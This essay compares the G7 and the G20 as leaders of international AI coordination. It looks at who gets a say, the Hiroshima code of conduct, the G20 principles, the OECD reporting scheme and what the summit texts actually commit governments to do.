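# Should the G20 rather than the G7 lead international AI coordination?

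## The two forums and their record on AI

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal groups of governments. Their leaders meet once a year, and their ministers and officials meet far more often. They try to agree on what each government will do at home about problems that cross borders, which now include artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a detailed voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. India, Brazil and South Africa, which chaired the G20 in turn from 2023 to 2025, pressed for the broader group to take the lead so that developing countries would have a say in the rules.

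Neither group has treaty powers. Both try to get governments to agree on a shared text, then hope that those governments and the companies under them will act on it. Which group should lead therefore depends a good deal on who has a seat, who writes the first draft and who can block the final version.

### How the G7 works

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union has participated fully since 1981 but is not counted as one of the seven, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* Six of the countries began meeting in 1975, during an inflation and oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it for annexing Crimea. All seven are rich democracies, and together they produced about 45 percent of the world's output in 2025.

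The G7 has no charter or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency each calendar year, which gives it most of the practical power. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), the presidency hosts the summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings, supplies the resources and decides which outside countries to invite. France's programme for 2026 had seven ministerial tracks, including one on digital matters, and almost 60 working groups. Sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, negotiate the texts for months so that the leaders have nearly finished drafts at the summit.

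The G7's decisions are not legally binding. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* gives the usual reason they still matter, which is that the members have so much combined political and economic influence that other countries and international organisations look to their decisions. Even seven governments with similar outlooks can fail to agree. The 2025 and 2026 summits both ended without a joint communiqué, the single document that sets out everything the leaders have agreed, and the leaders instead issued separate statements on narrower subjects.

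### How the G20 works

The G20 started in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Presidents and prime ministers joined in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The 19 are the G7 countries and Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. The members account for 85 percent of world output and about two-thirds of the world's people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?* Like the G7, the group has a rotating presidency, no staff of its own and no power to make international law.

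Decisions need consensus, which means that a text goes through only if no member objects. Bradlow, in *The G20*, traces how a text makes its way up to the leaders. The presidency writes an "issues note" for each working group, mixing unfinished business from earlier years with whatever it wants to add. Seven of these groups belong to the finance track, which finance ministries and central banks run, and fifteen to the sherpa track, which covers most other subjects, including the digital economy. The chairs of the groups report upwards. Deputy-level officials narrow the disagreements, and ministers then try to negotiate a communiqué. If they fail, the minister in the chair issues a chair's summary of the meeting instead. All this paper feeds the leaders' communiqué at the summit. The process takes more than 100 meetings a year, and outside groups of businesses, unions and think tanks lobby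 it as it goes along. (The think-tank network for the G20 is the T20; its G7 counterpart is the T7.)

G20 ministers discussed AI in September 2026 at a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) records agreement under six headings, from innovation policy to supply chains. The meeting was the first in a series leading to the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). This timing gave the American hosts an early advantage. Stan (2026) observed in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that other governments would spend three months negotiating against Washington's opening position that the G20 should create no new AI bodies.

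Stan also argues that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home, even though it is not binding. It is hard to know how often that happens, but the G20 itself does refer back to its earlier texts. In their 2026 statement, G20 ministers acknowledged the AI principles that the group adopted in 2019.

Some continuity also comes from the troika, in which the previous, current and next presidencies support one another. South Africa, the United States and the United Kingdom should have formed the troika for 2026, but Washington did not invite South Africa to Miami. A seat in the G20 is therefore less secure than the membership list suggests. *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (Sunny K S, 2026) links the host's influence to the group's lack of a founding charter or secretariat. When foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October, Poland, which wants to join, attended as a guest, while South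 Africa was absent. South Africa remains a member, however, and by then it was already talking to the British about the following year, as Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reported.

### Seven governments at both tables

Every G7 member also sits in the G20, as does the European Union, and sometimes the same official handles both forums. The French president's diplomatic adviser is traditionally sherpa for both groups, according to the French Foreign Ministry, and one department of the ministry prepares both sets of summits.

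The G7 countries also belong to the G20, so the dispute is about which forum they use first, and for what. They can agree on a draft among themselves and then take it to the larger group, or they can begin with China, India and Brazil present and leave the details for later. The order probably affects the wording a great deal, because once seven governments have traded concessions to finish a text, they are reluctant to reopen it. The other G20 members may then be able to accept or reject the text but not change much of it.

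Invitations slightly blur the distinction between the two forums. Canada invited Australia, Brazil, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates to the 2025 G7 summit at Kananaskis. The G7 members and invitees together included 14 of the G20's 19 countries, but not China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, France considered inviting China in 2026 but did not, though President Emmanuel Macron held a virtual meeting with China's vice premier. Guests, unlike members, need a new invitation from each host and cannot hold up agreement on a text.

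### The record since 2019

*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. The language of race and rivalry never appeared in the passages on AI governance, whichever country held the presidency. This finding is only about wording, which diplomats choose to avoid offence. Turobov acknowledges that technical collaboration may be limited in practice, and that the documents barely cover who owns AI systems and who profits from them.

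In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) found that digital matters made up 47 percent of all the commitments leaders made at the G7's Kananaskis summit. The share fell at the next summit, in Evian, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders there for a working session, the first time AI company chiefs had done so. These shares indicate how much attention leaders gave to digital matters, but not whether they kept their commitments.

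The main dates are these:

- 2019: Under Japan's presidency the G20 adopted its non-binding AI Principles, which it drew from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.
- 2023: G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in Japan.
- 2023: At the New Delhi summit the G20 pledged to cooperate on international governance of AI and admitted the African Union.
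- 2024: At the Rio de Janeiro summit the G20 committed itself to using AI "for good and for all".
- June 2025: G7 leaders at Kananaskis, Canada, issued a statement on AI for prosperity, largely about helping businesses adopt it.
- November 2025: South Africa hosted the G20 in Johannesburg, the first G20 summit in Africa, and the United States boycotted it.
- June 2026: G7 leaders met AI company chiefs at Evian, France.
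- September 2026: G20 ministers agreed the Chapel Hill statement on emerging technologies.
- 14 and 15 December 2026: G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami.
- November 2027: G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester, under a British presidency.

### What leading would involve

Supporters of a G20 lead argue that AI affects everyone, and that rules written without China, India, Africa or Latin America will have no legitimacy with most of the people who must live under them. The G20 already brings leaders from those places together with leaders from the United States and Europe, so no new body is needed.

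The G7's defenders answer that a small group with shared values can agree on demanding rules before the technology changes much. Its members include the home government of several leading AI companies, and it has a working code of conduct to build on. They expect the code would lose its difficult parts in the G20, where each of the 21 members has a veto.

The cases for the G20 and the G7 partly concern different tasks. Leading coordination involves at least four: setting the agenda, writing norms, monitoring compliance and coordinating in a crisis. A forum might do one of them well and another badly.

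In both groups, the presidency mainly decides which AI problems governments discuss, and it changes hands every year. But governments shape a G20 presidency at least a year ahead, according to Rogers (2026) in *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, inherited his predecessor's plans for 2027. Burnham has since added AI safety to the aims for the Manchester summit and proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact, as IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). The United States takes the chair of the G7 in the same year. Anyone who backs one forum because of its current chair may therefore have to switch within months.

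Norms here are non-binding principles and codes of conduct for governments and companies. In theory, detailed norms are harder to agree on in a larger forum, because each additional member might object. After ministers met in Chapel Hill, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, remarked that "achieving consensus in the G20 is no small feat". The principles the ministers agreed on there fit under three headings, covering research, bringing products to market and adopting new technology.

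Neither group has its own staff to check whether commitments are kept, so both rely on outside help. The OECD runs the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code. According to the French Foreign Ministry, G7 leaders meeting in Apulia, Italy, in 2024 also adopted a mechanism to certify those who apply the code successfully. Bradlow judges that G20 countries usually carry out most, but not all, of what they agree. In one well-known case, G20 leaders adopted a plan in 2014 to make their economies 2.1 percent larger by 2018 and missed the target.

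Coordinating in a crisis takes a different skill, because there is no year of sherpa meetings to prepare the text. The G20 earned its reputation by coordinating in the crisis of 2008 and 2009, when its members agreed on spending measures worth $4 trillion and set up the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the world's financial system. Bradlow finds that the group did much worse in the COVID-19 pandemic. The G7 has coordinated sanctions on Russia, and in 2024 it agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion against the profits from frozen Russian assets.

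Both groups have started to connect this emergency work to AI. Around the time of the Chapel Hill meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, Stan reported. The G7 leaders at Evian want their own cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models, the most capable current AI systems.

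## Inclusion and legitimacy: who gets a say

Supporters of a G20 lead argue that people who have to live with AI rules should help write them. They say the G7's rules affect people far outside its seven member countries, because companies and standards bodies spread those rules abroad, and that the G20 represents enough of these people to write the rules instead. Someone can accept the principle and still doubt that the G20 is representative enough to meet it.

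### Why outsiders want a part in the drafting

The UN Secretary-General set up an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), argues that equity demands a meaningful role for more voices in decisions about a technology that affects everyone. The report also found that the major initiatives paid little attention to subjects that some regions cared about, such as access to computing power, the data used to train AI, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war. Governments outside these initiatives can't easily put such subjects on the agenda.

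The harms may also fall unevenly. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* reports that Africa has 2 percent of the world's data centres. It places the risks of AI mainly in the Global South and the computing power in the North. Risk is much harder to measure than the number of data centres, but if the claim is even roughly right, the countries with the least influence over how companies build AI have a strong reason to want influence over the rules.

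The UN group also argued on practical grounds that any ban on a dangerous use of AI will hold only if countries everywhere accept it. A small club that wants worldwide safety, or compatible rules across borders, may therefore undermine its own goals by leaving most countries out. But the UN group accepted that selective membership was understandable early on, while governments were still experimenting. That defence fitted the G7 well in 2023, but it gets weaker each year the code stays in use.

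### How rules reach countries that did not write them

The fullest case for the G20 is *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance* (Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman, 2023), a policy brief written for the T20 during India's presidency. It describes an "AI Big Three" of China, the European Union and the United States, where the 200 most influential digital technology companies have their headquarters. These companies' ethical frameworks shape how the industry governs itself. The three powers also promote their own technical standards abroad, and a country that buys the products gets the standards with them, whether or not they suit its needs.

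The Hiroshima code, which came after the brief, has spread in a similar way. Anthropic reports on its safety policy through the code's reporting scheme. If a developer changes a model to satisfy the code, customers in Nairobi and São Paulo probably get the changed model too. Regulators also borrow from one another. Singapore and Japan are comparing the code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so that companies can see where the two agree. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that use of the G7's guidelines and code is spreading to countries across the Global South, and presents this as a good thing.

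However, the brief's complaint is mainly about the Big Three, not the G7. China is not a G7 member, and the brief's table of the main institutions in AI governance omits the G7, perhaps because the Hiroshima process was only a month old. All of the Big Three belong to the G20, so moving the work there would include them along with some of the governments they have ignored.

Ahmed and colleagues seem to have seen this difficulty, because they asked for more than a change of venue. They wanted the G20 to create a coordinating committee for AI and data, with a working group for the Global South inside it. The working group would give technical help, pay for research partnerships and offer scholarships. Regional bodies such as the African Union Commission, ASEAN and the South American trade bloc Mercosur would join the G20's members on the committee, and people from the Global South would be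 present when it was created and when it drafted standards and regulations. Ahmed and colleagues cite the Financial Stability Board and the joint project with the OECD against corporate tax avoidance as evidence that the G20 can manage such things, but they concede that it has little ability to enforce policies on its members. Their argument from inclusion therefore supports a reformed G20 and is a good deal weaker for the G20 as it stands.

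### What India, Brazil and South Africa did with the chair

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the New Delhi summit that the G20 should create a framework for "human-centric" AI governance, TechCentral reported in September 2023. At the same meeting, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, suggested a scientific body like the UN's climate panel. India's larger project was digital public infrastructure, or shared systems for identity, payments and data on which governments and businesses can build services. The leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for such systems and India's plan for a public collection of examples. India was offering other countries a model it had already used at home rather than asking rich countries for help.

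*The G20 and Global AI Governance* (Radu, 2024) identifies the priority of Brazil's G20 presidency as AI for sustainable development and the reduction of inequality. This concern extended to jobs because, as Radu notes, AI had already started to displace workers. Radu considers Brazil's year crucial because it fell between the Indian and South African presidencies, so three developing countries in a row could build on each other's agendas. Radu also wants the G20 to support the UN's work on AI and bring some order to the many overlapping initiatives, a more modest role than writing the world's rules.

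South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation in 2025 and launched the AI for Africa initiative to improve the continent's access to computing power, skills and data. With the African Union, it also brought ubuntu, roughly the idea that people are people through other people, into the Johannesburg summit. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, from the European development policy think tank ECDPM, counts this as a success. It also warns against a world of "standards-setters" and "standards-takers", in which African governments adopt rules others have written. The American boycott of the summit limited South Africa's ability to address this divide.

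The three presidencies shifted the G20's discussions to development, inequality and access, whereas the Hiroshima code covers the conduct of companies that build advanced models. But none of them set up the open committee that Ahmed and colleagues had asked for. South Africa's task force came closest, but it was part of a single year's programme. The most lasting change in who has a say was the African Union's admission in 2023, which affects every subject the G20 discusses.

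### Does the G20 represent enough of the world?

The UN advisory body checked which countries were party to each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. The G7 members were the only countries party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none.

People often use this figure against the G7, but the sample included the G20 AI Principles of 2019 as well as a G7 ministers' statement of 2023. The other five were the OECD's principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. The 118 countries were therefore outside the G20's text too. The count by UN regional group was as follows:

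| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Nine of the 118 missing countries were among the top 60 AI nations, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's slides on *Governing AI for Humanity*.

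The G20 is only a little more inclusive than the G7 by number of countries. The G7 leaves out 186 of the UN's 193 members, and the G20's 19 countries leave out 174. But the G20 represents far more people, because it adds China, India, Indonesia and Brazil. Supporters of the G20 should probably argue from population, not the number of countries.

The count also somewhat understates the reach of today's G20. The UN group did not treat a country as a party just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union, and the African Union joined the G20 four years after the G20 adopted its AI Principles. If the African Union's seat counted for all its members, the 48 African countries would come off the list, leaving 70, nearly all of them in Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean.

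But more than fifty governments share that one African seat, and it is useful to them only when they agree. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that African states will keep negotiating individually with the dominant powers unless they treat the African Union's AI strategy as their common baseline. It also says that some African governments both regulate AI and use it in ways that undermine democracy, and it calls for independent bodies to oversee them. The same worry applies to any forum of governments. About two-thirds of the world's people live in G20 members, but many have little influence over what their governments say there.

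### The UN's stronger claim to inclusion

On inclusion alone, the UN would beat both groups. The advisory body deliberately left UN texts out of its sample, so a country absent from all seven initiatives may still have taken part in UN initiatives. But universal agreement does not guarantee that governments will act. All 193 member states adopted an AI ethics recommendation in 2021 through UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, yet Radu found in 2024 that fewer than a quarter of them had put its policy tools into practice.

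The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments have since created both. The General Assembly set their terms by consensus in August 2025. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, Newsday reported.

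El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. For the next session, in New York in May 2027, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists one co-chair from South Korea and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis. Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest states in the world, cannot hold the G20 presidency because it is not a member.

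Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcomed the wider participation. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the largest share. But they found the results limited. The Dialogue cannot turn discussion into enforceable commitments, and the United States stayed away. The Dialogue also largely avoided the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance. The advisory body had listed AI in armed conflict among the subjects that the smaller initiatives neglected, so including more countries was not enough to get it discussed.

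The Dialogue has weakened the G20's claim to be the natural forum for excluded countries. Research ICT Africa, writing just before the Geneva meeting, described "exclusive multilateral clubs" as filling a vacuum and placed its hopes in the UN. Narayanan and Danish (2026), in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, likewise wanted the UN's new bodies to continue the work and the Global South to be fairly included across the various processes. Supporters of the G20 now need to argue that it is inclusive enough and better placed than the UN to get something done.

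### The G7's friends and guests

The G7 has known for some time that inclusiveness is a problem. In *Advancing the G7's Relationship with Africa through AI* (2024), CSIS, a Washington think tank that admired the Hiroshima process, called it one of the group's biggest challenges. China was already dismissing the G7 as an "elite club". CSIS advised the G7 to include the African Union in its Hiroshima talks and to take account of the AI strategy the union was then writing.

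Japan's main answer was the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*). By March 2026 it had 66 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026). That is more than three times as many countries as the G20 has.

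The membership is uneven, though. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the European Union as of October 2025. Thirty-one of the countries were European and only three (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria) were African. Fourteen of the G20's 19 countries had joined, including India and Indonesia. Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not, although Brazil sent an observer to the meeting in Tokyo the following March. Of the three countries that had used the G20 chair to press for a wider forum, only India had joined.

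The Friends Group is a voluntary framework for countries that support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima process. Members do not have to pass a law or make their companies follow the code, but they also gain little power. In its action plan for the year, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) promised workshops, seminars, training courses and websites where members and companies share what they know, but nothing in the plan would let members revise the code. Thailand's foreign ministry planned a workshop with the OECD to gather Southeast Asian views on a toolkit for applying AI principles, but the aim was to align the region with the existing texts.

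Some of the help is still useful. The UN Development Programme, a partner of the Friends Group, planned to help 14 African governments with computing power and technical training through its AI Hub. Japan announced its own AI training for Africa in August 2025, and in March 2026 it brought officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan. For a ministry with few AI specialists, this help may matter more than a role in drafting principles, although it still makes the G7 countries the teachers.

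Summit invitations give countries outside the G7 closer contact with its leaders. At Evian in June 2026, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which asked finance ministers and central bank governors to look further into the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on jobs. All three guests have an interest in that. But the closing lines describe the statement as the outcome of discussion "between G7 members", which had benefited from exchanges of views with partner countries.

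### Whether endorsement amounts to a say

Kenya joined the Friends Group on 14 May 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The G7 had finished the code months earlier, so Kenya could support the process or stay out, but it could not change the wording. At Evian, it had at least some chance to comment on a text before publication, though outsiders cannot tell how much its comments changed because the drafts are private.

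The G20 would not obviously give Kenya more of a say. Kenya has no seat of its own there and has to work through the African Union, where it must first persuade other governments. At the UN it can speak for itself. Brazil's position is almost the reverse, since it was only an observer at the Tokyo meeting but has a full seat in the G20 and has chaired it. Which forum seems more legitimate depends partly on which developing country is being considered, and the large ones gain most from a move to the G20.

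The UN advisory body doubted that opening the Hiroshima process to supporters would deliver representation quickly or widely enough. That seems right as things stand. Endorsement gives a country some leverage, because the G7 wants others to use its code and they can refuse. Supporters would have a real say if they could propose amendments and the G7 had to answer them. The OECD began a pilot in March 2026 to revise the code's reporting scheme, which is an opportunity to make this change.

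The G20's record on drafting is mixed. China, India and South Africa were not members of the OECD, whose principles the G20 took over in 2019, so they too adopted a text that others had largely written. But any of them could have stopped the G20 from adopting the principles by objecting, whereas no country outside the G7, including those in the Friends Group, could have stopped the Hiroshima code.

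## Commitment: what the G7 and G20 texts ask of governments

Summit texts contain hundreds of promises, many of which would be hard to break. Researchers at the University of Toronto track the G7 and the G20, and count as a commitment any "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" (Wu and Kaur, 2025, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*). By that standard, Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, found 47 commitments in the AI statement that G7 leaders issued at Kananaskis, including "We will power AI now and into the future".

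Four questions are therefore a better guide to what governments have taken on than the number of promises: who has to act (a government or a company), how strong the verb is, how specific the action is, and whether anyone checks afterwards. A government puts more of its reputation at stake when it says it "will" do something than when it says it "aims to", and very little when it only "encourages" something. None of these verbs creates a legal duty. The table answers the four questions for the main AI texts.

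| Text | Who has to act | Usual verbs | Most specific request | Official follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7: Hiroshima code, 2023 | AI developers | "should" | Test models for named dangers before release | Voluntary reports to the OECD, which does not verify them |
| G7: Kananaskis, 2025 | Governments | "will", "commit to", "intend to" | Write a work plan on AI and energy by the end of 2025 | Ministers report back at later meetings |
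| G7: Evian growth statement, 2026 | Finance ministers, central banks, cyber experts | "ask" | Share more information about frontier models | None stated |
| G20: AI Principles, 2019 | AI developers and users, then governments | "should" | Manage risks at every stage of a system's life | None |
| G20: New Delhi, 2023 | Governments | "will" | Regulate in a way that favours innovation and considers risks | None |
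| G20: Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Governments | "will work with" | Work with digital platforms on transparency | None |
| G20: Johannesburg, 2025 | Governments | "will work to", "encourage" | Widen African access to computing power | None |
| G20: Chapel Hill, 2026 | Governments | "aim to", "seek to" | Try out AI in public services and measure the results | Each government evaluates its own projects |

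### The Hiroshima code

The most demanding text in the table, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is mostly for companies. It lists eleven actions. The first two are to find and fix dangers before and after a model's release. Developers should also publish what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, adopt risk policies, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The other five actions cover labels for AI-made content, safety research, work on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and data handling.

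The first action is quite specific about testing. Developers should use both their own testers and independent outsiders at several points before release. The G7 lists the dangers to look for, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. But it does not say which test results should stop a release. Developers should not deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, and each company decides what counts as substantial.

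G7 governments gave themselves much less to do. They promised to develop proposals for monitoring how companies apply the code and to review the text as the technology changed. They also said companies should follow the code while governments worked on more lasting rules, but they did not promise any particular rule or date.

The G7 did keep its promise on monitoring. Its ministers committed to monitoring at a meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024, and the G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to do it. The OECD opened its reporting scheme in February 2025, about fifteen months after the G7 published the code.

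### What companies report to the OECD

Participating companies answer questions on how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD publishes the full answers under each company's name. At the end of November 2026 it listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years.

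Participation seems to depend partly on which country holds the G7 presidency. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the presidency. No organisation from Britain, Italy or China reported in either year.

The scheme has also moved away from the companies the G7 wrote the code for. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version with simpler forms and separate questions for firms that build models, those that build applications on them and those that only use them. Organisations reporting in 2026 include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Their reports may help customers, but they add little to what governments know about frontier AI.

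More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete the new form. Six months later, fewer than half of them had a new report on the OECD's list. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one, and the scheme has no penalty for missing reports.

The OECD also warns readers that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" companies' reports before publication. The mechanism that the French Foreign Ministry described as certification is a brand for participating organisations, and the OECD states that it does not certify compliance with the code.

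The reports still have some value because a company can be embarrassed if its public description of its testing turns out to be false, and regulators can compare answers from year to year. The OECD's analysis of the first round found many organisations developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), though that finding is based on the organisations' own accounts.

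### What G7 governments promised to do themselves

At Kananaskis, the G7 leaders made commitments for their own governments, mostly about growth. In the *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025), they committed to speeding up the use of AI in public services, helping small businesses adopt it and meeting AI's demand for energy. Kirton counts only eight of the 47 commitments as recognising any risk, compared with 21 of 24 at the 2018 Charlevoix summit, where the G7 made its first AI commitments.

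Several of the Kananaskis promises were for specific outputs, though only the work plan on AI and energy had a deadline. Energy ministers agreed that plan in Toronto at the end of October 2025, two months early. In December, ministers in Montréal agreed the promised guide to AI for small businesses, as the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) records. So the G7 can follow up when it wants to, but these tasks were fairly easy because a plan or a guide does not require any government to restrain a company.

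The G7 returned to risk in 2026, with softer requests. In the *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), issued in Paris in May, ministers acknowledged that criminals or hostile states might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. Their response was to "initiate discussions" on making different methods of risk assessment easier to compare. At Evian in June, leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors only "to further discuss" AI. They set no deadline, requested no report, and qualified their request to the cyber expert group with "as appropriate".

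Bitter quotes a stronger commitment from Evian, where leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. If governments turned that into a shared testing procedure, it would go further than anything else in the table. The agreement does not settle who would run the evaluations or whether companies would have to submit to them.

The G7 and G20 take similar positions on finance. G20 finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, ten weeks after the G7's Evian summit. They backed investment in AI and called for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*.

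### The G20 texts before 2026

The G20's AI Principles of 2019 have two parts. The first gives five principles for people who develop or use AI, such as fairness, transparency and safety. The second gives five recommendations for governments, such as investing in research and training workers. The G20 "supports" the first part but only "takes note of" the second, so even here governments endorsed the principles for developers and users more firmly than the recommendations for themselves.

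Leaders' summits have since added topics more often than obligations. The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2025) from Johannesburg lists twelve concerns, including human rights, safety and human oversight, that "must be addressed". New Delhi's 2023 declaration contained nearly the same list. Despite the strong "must", the sentence assigns the task to no one, so a government could agree to it without changing anything.

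The Johannesburg leaders were more specific about Africa. They welcomed the AI for Africa initiative and encouraged voluntary contributions of money and expertise, but did not name a sum or a contributor. Kirton counted five AI commitments among the summit's 195 and judged most unambitious. He was arguing for the G7 to lead, but the summit's text supports his judgment.

### Chapel Hill and the Carolina Principles

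In the G20 statement from Chapel Hill, ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Members may still take part in "international discussions". Both phrases also appear in the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which the ministers issued with the statement. The principles contain 24 items in three lists, each of which opens with "We aim to".

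The items are mainly about getting new products to market. Governments aim to simplify research grants, speed up permits for pilot projects and buy new technology early so that it has a first customer. They also aim to offer regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some rules. When they consider regulation, they should weigh the disadvantages of adopting a technology late or not at all. The principles are less explicit about weighing the disadvantages of adopting it too early.

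Ministers also prefer existing rules for each sector to new rules for AI. This makes sense for many uses. A medical regulator, for example, knows more about software that reads X-rays than a new AI office would. The approach works less well for a frontier model, which a company may finish training before anyone knows whether hospitals, banks or hackers will use it. No sector regulator is clearly responsible at that point. The principles leave room for new rules on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle, so a government could regulate frontier models and still follow the text.

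The sovereignty clause works in a similar way. The United States can cite it to refuse a G20 body for AI, and the European Union can cite it to keep its own AI law if other members complain. Because each government remains free to set its own policy, the G20 has very little to coordinate.

Ministers used firmer verbs where they already agreed. They "will pursue" practical steps to use AI in public services and teach digital skills. Even on skills, the G20's *AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) use weaker wording, listing nine things that members "will seek to" do with voluntary support from companies and universities. Ministers set no date for reporting progress.

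The G7 also uses soft verbs. Its leaders wrote "intend to" and "plan to" throughout the small-business part of the Kananaskis statement, and their ministers still produced the guide. Three months after Chapel Hill, it is too early to know whether G20 ministers will also follow through. But the G7 had promised a specific document, and the Chapel Hill texts contain few promises that can be checked in the same way.

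### One safeguard followed through the texts

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and it wants to release the model next month.

Under the Hiroshima code, the company should test for this danger, bring in outside testers, reduce the risks it finds and keep records. For each significant release, it should also publish the results of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It can also describe its methods to the OECD. All of this is voluntary, and no government has to read the results before the release.

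At Kananaskis, leaders added only a promise to make the OECD scheme better known. The Paris ministers offered talks on comparing risk assessments, which would include members of an international network on AI measurement and evaluation. Those talks could matter a good deal, because one company may rate a risk as low when another rates it as high, but they don't change what our company has to do next month.

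The G20's 2019 principles ask companies to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, but do not single out the moment of release. The later summit declarations only include "safety" in a list. The ministers at Chapel Hill want real-world trials to find out whether a technology works and to help it reach customers sooner. They mention "appropriate risk management" in sandboxes and encourage better measurement of AI, but do not ask anyone to check a model for dangerous abilities before release.

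Under the G7's Hiroshima code, developers should share information about incidents with one another and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. The G7 did not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting or name an office to receive reports. The Chapel Hill ministers did not mention AI incidents, although they asked for data that would allow "real-time disruption monitoring" of industrial supply chains.

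### What the compliance scores measure

Supporters of the G7 often point out that its members keep their promises. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, puts their compliance at 74 percent for AI and quantum commitments overall and 91 percent for the digital commitments made at Kananaskis.

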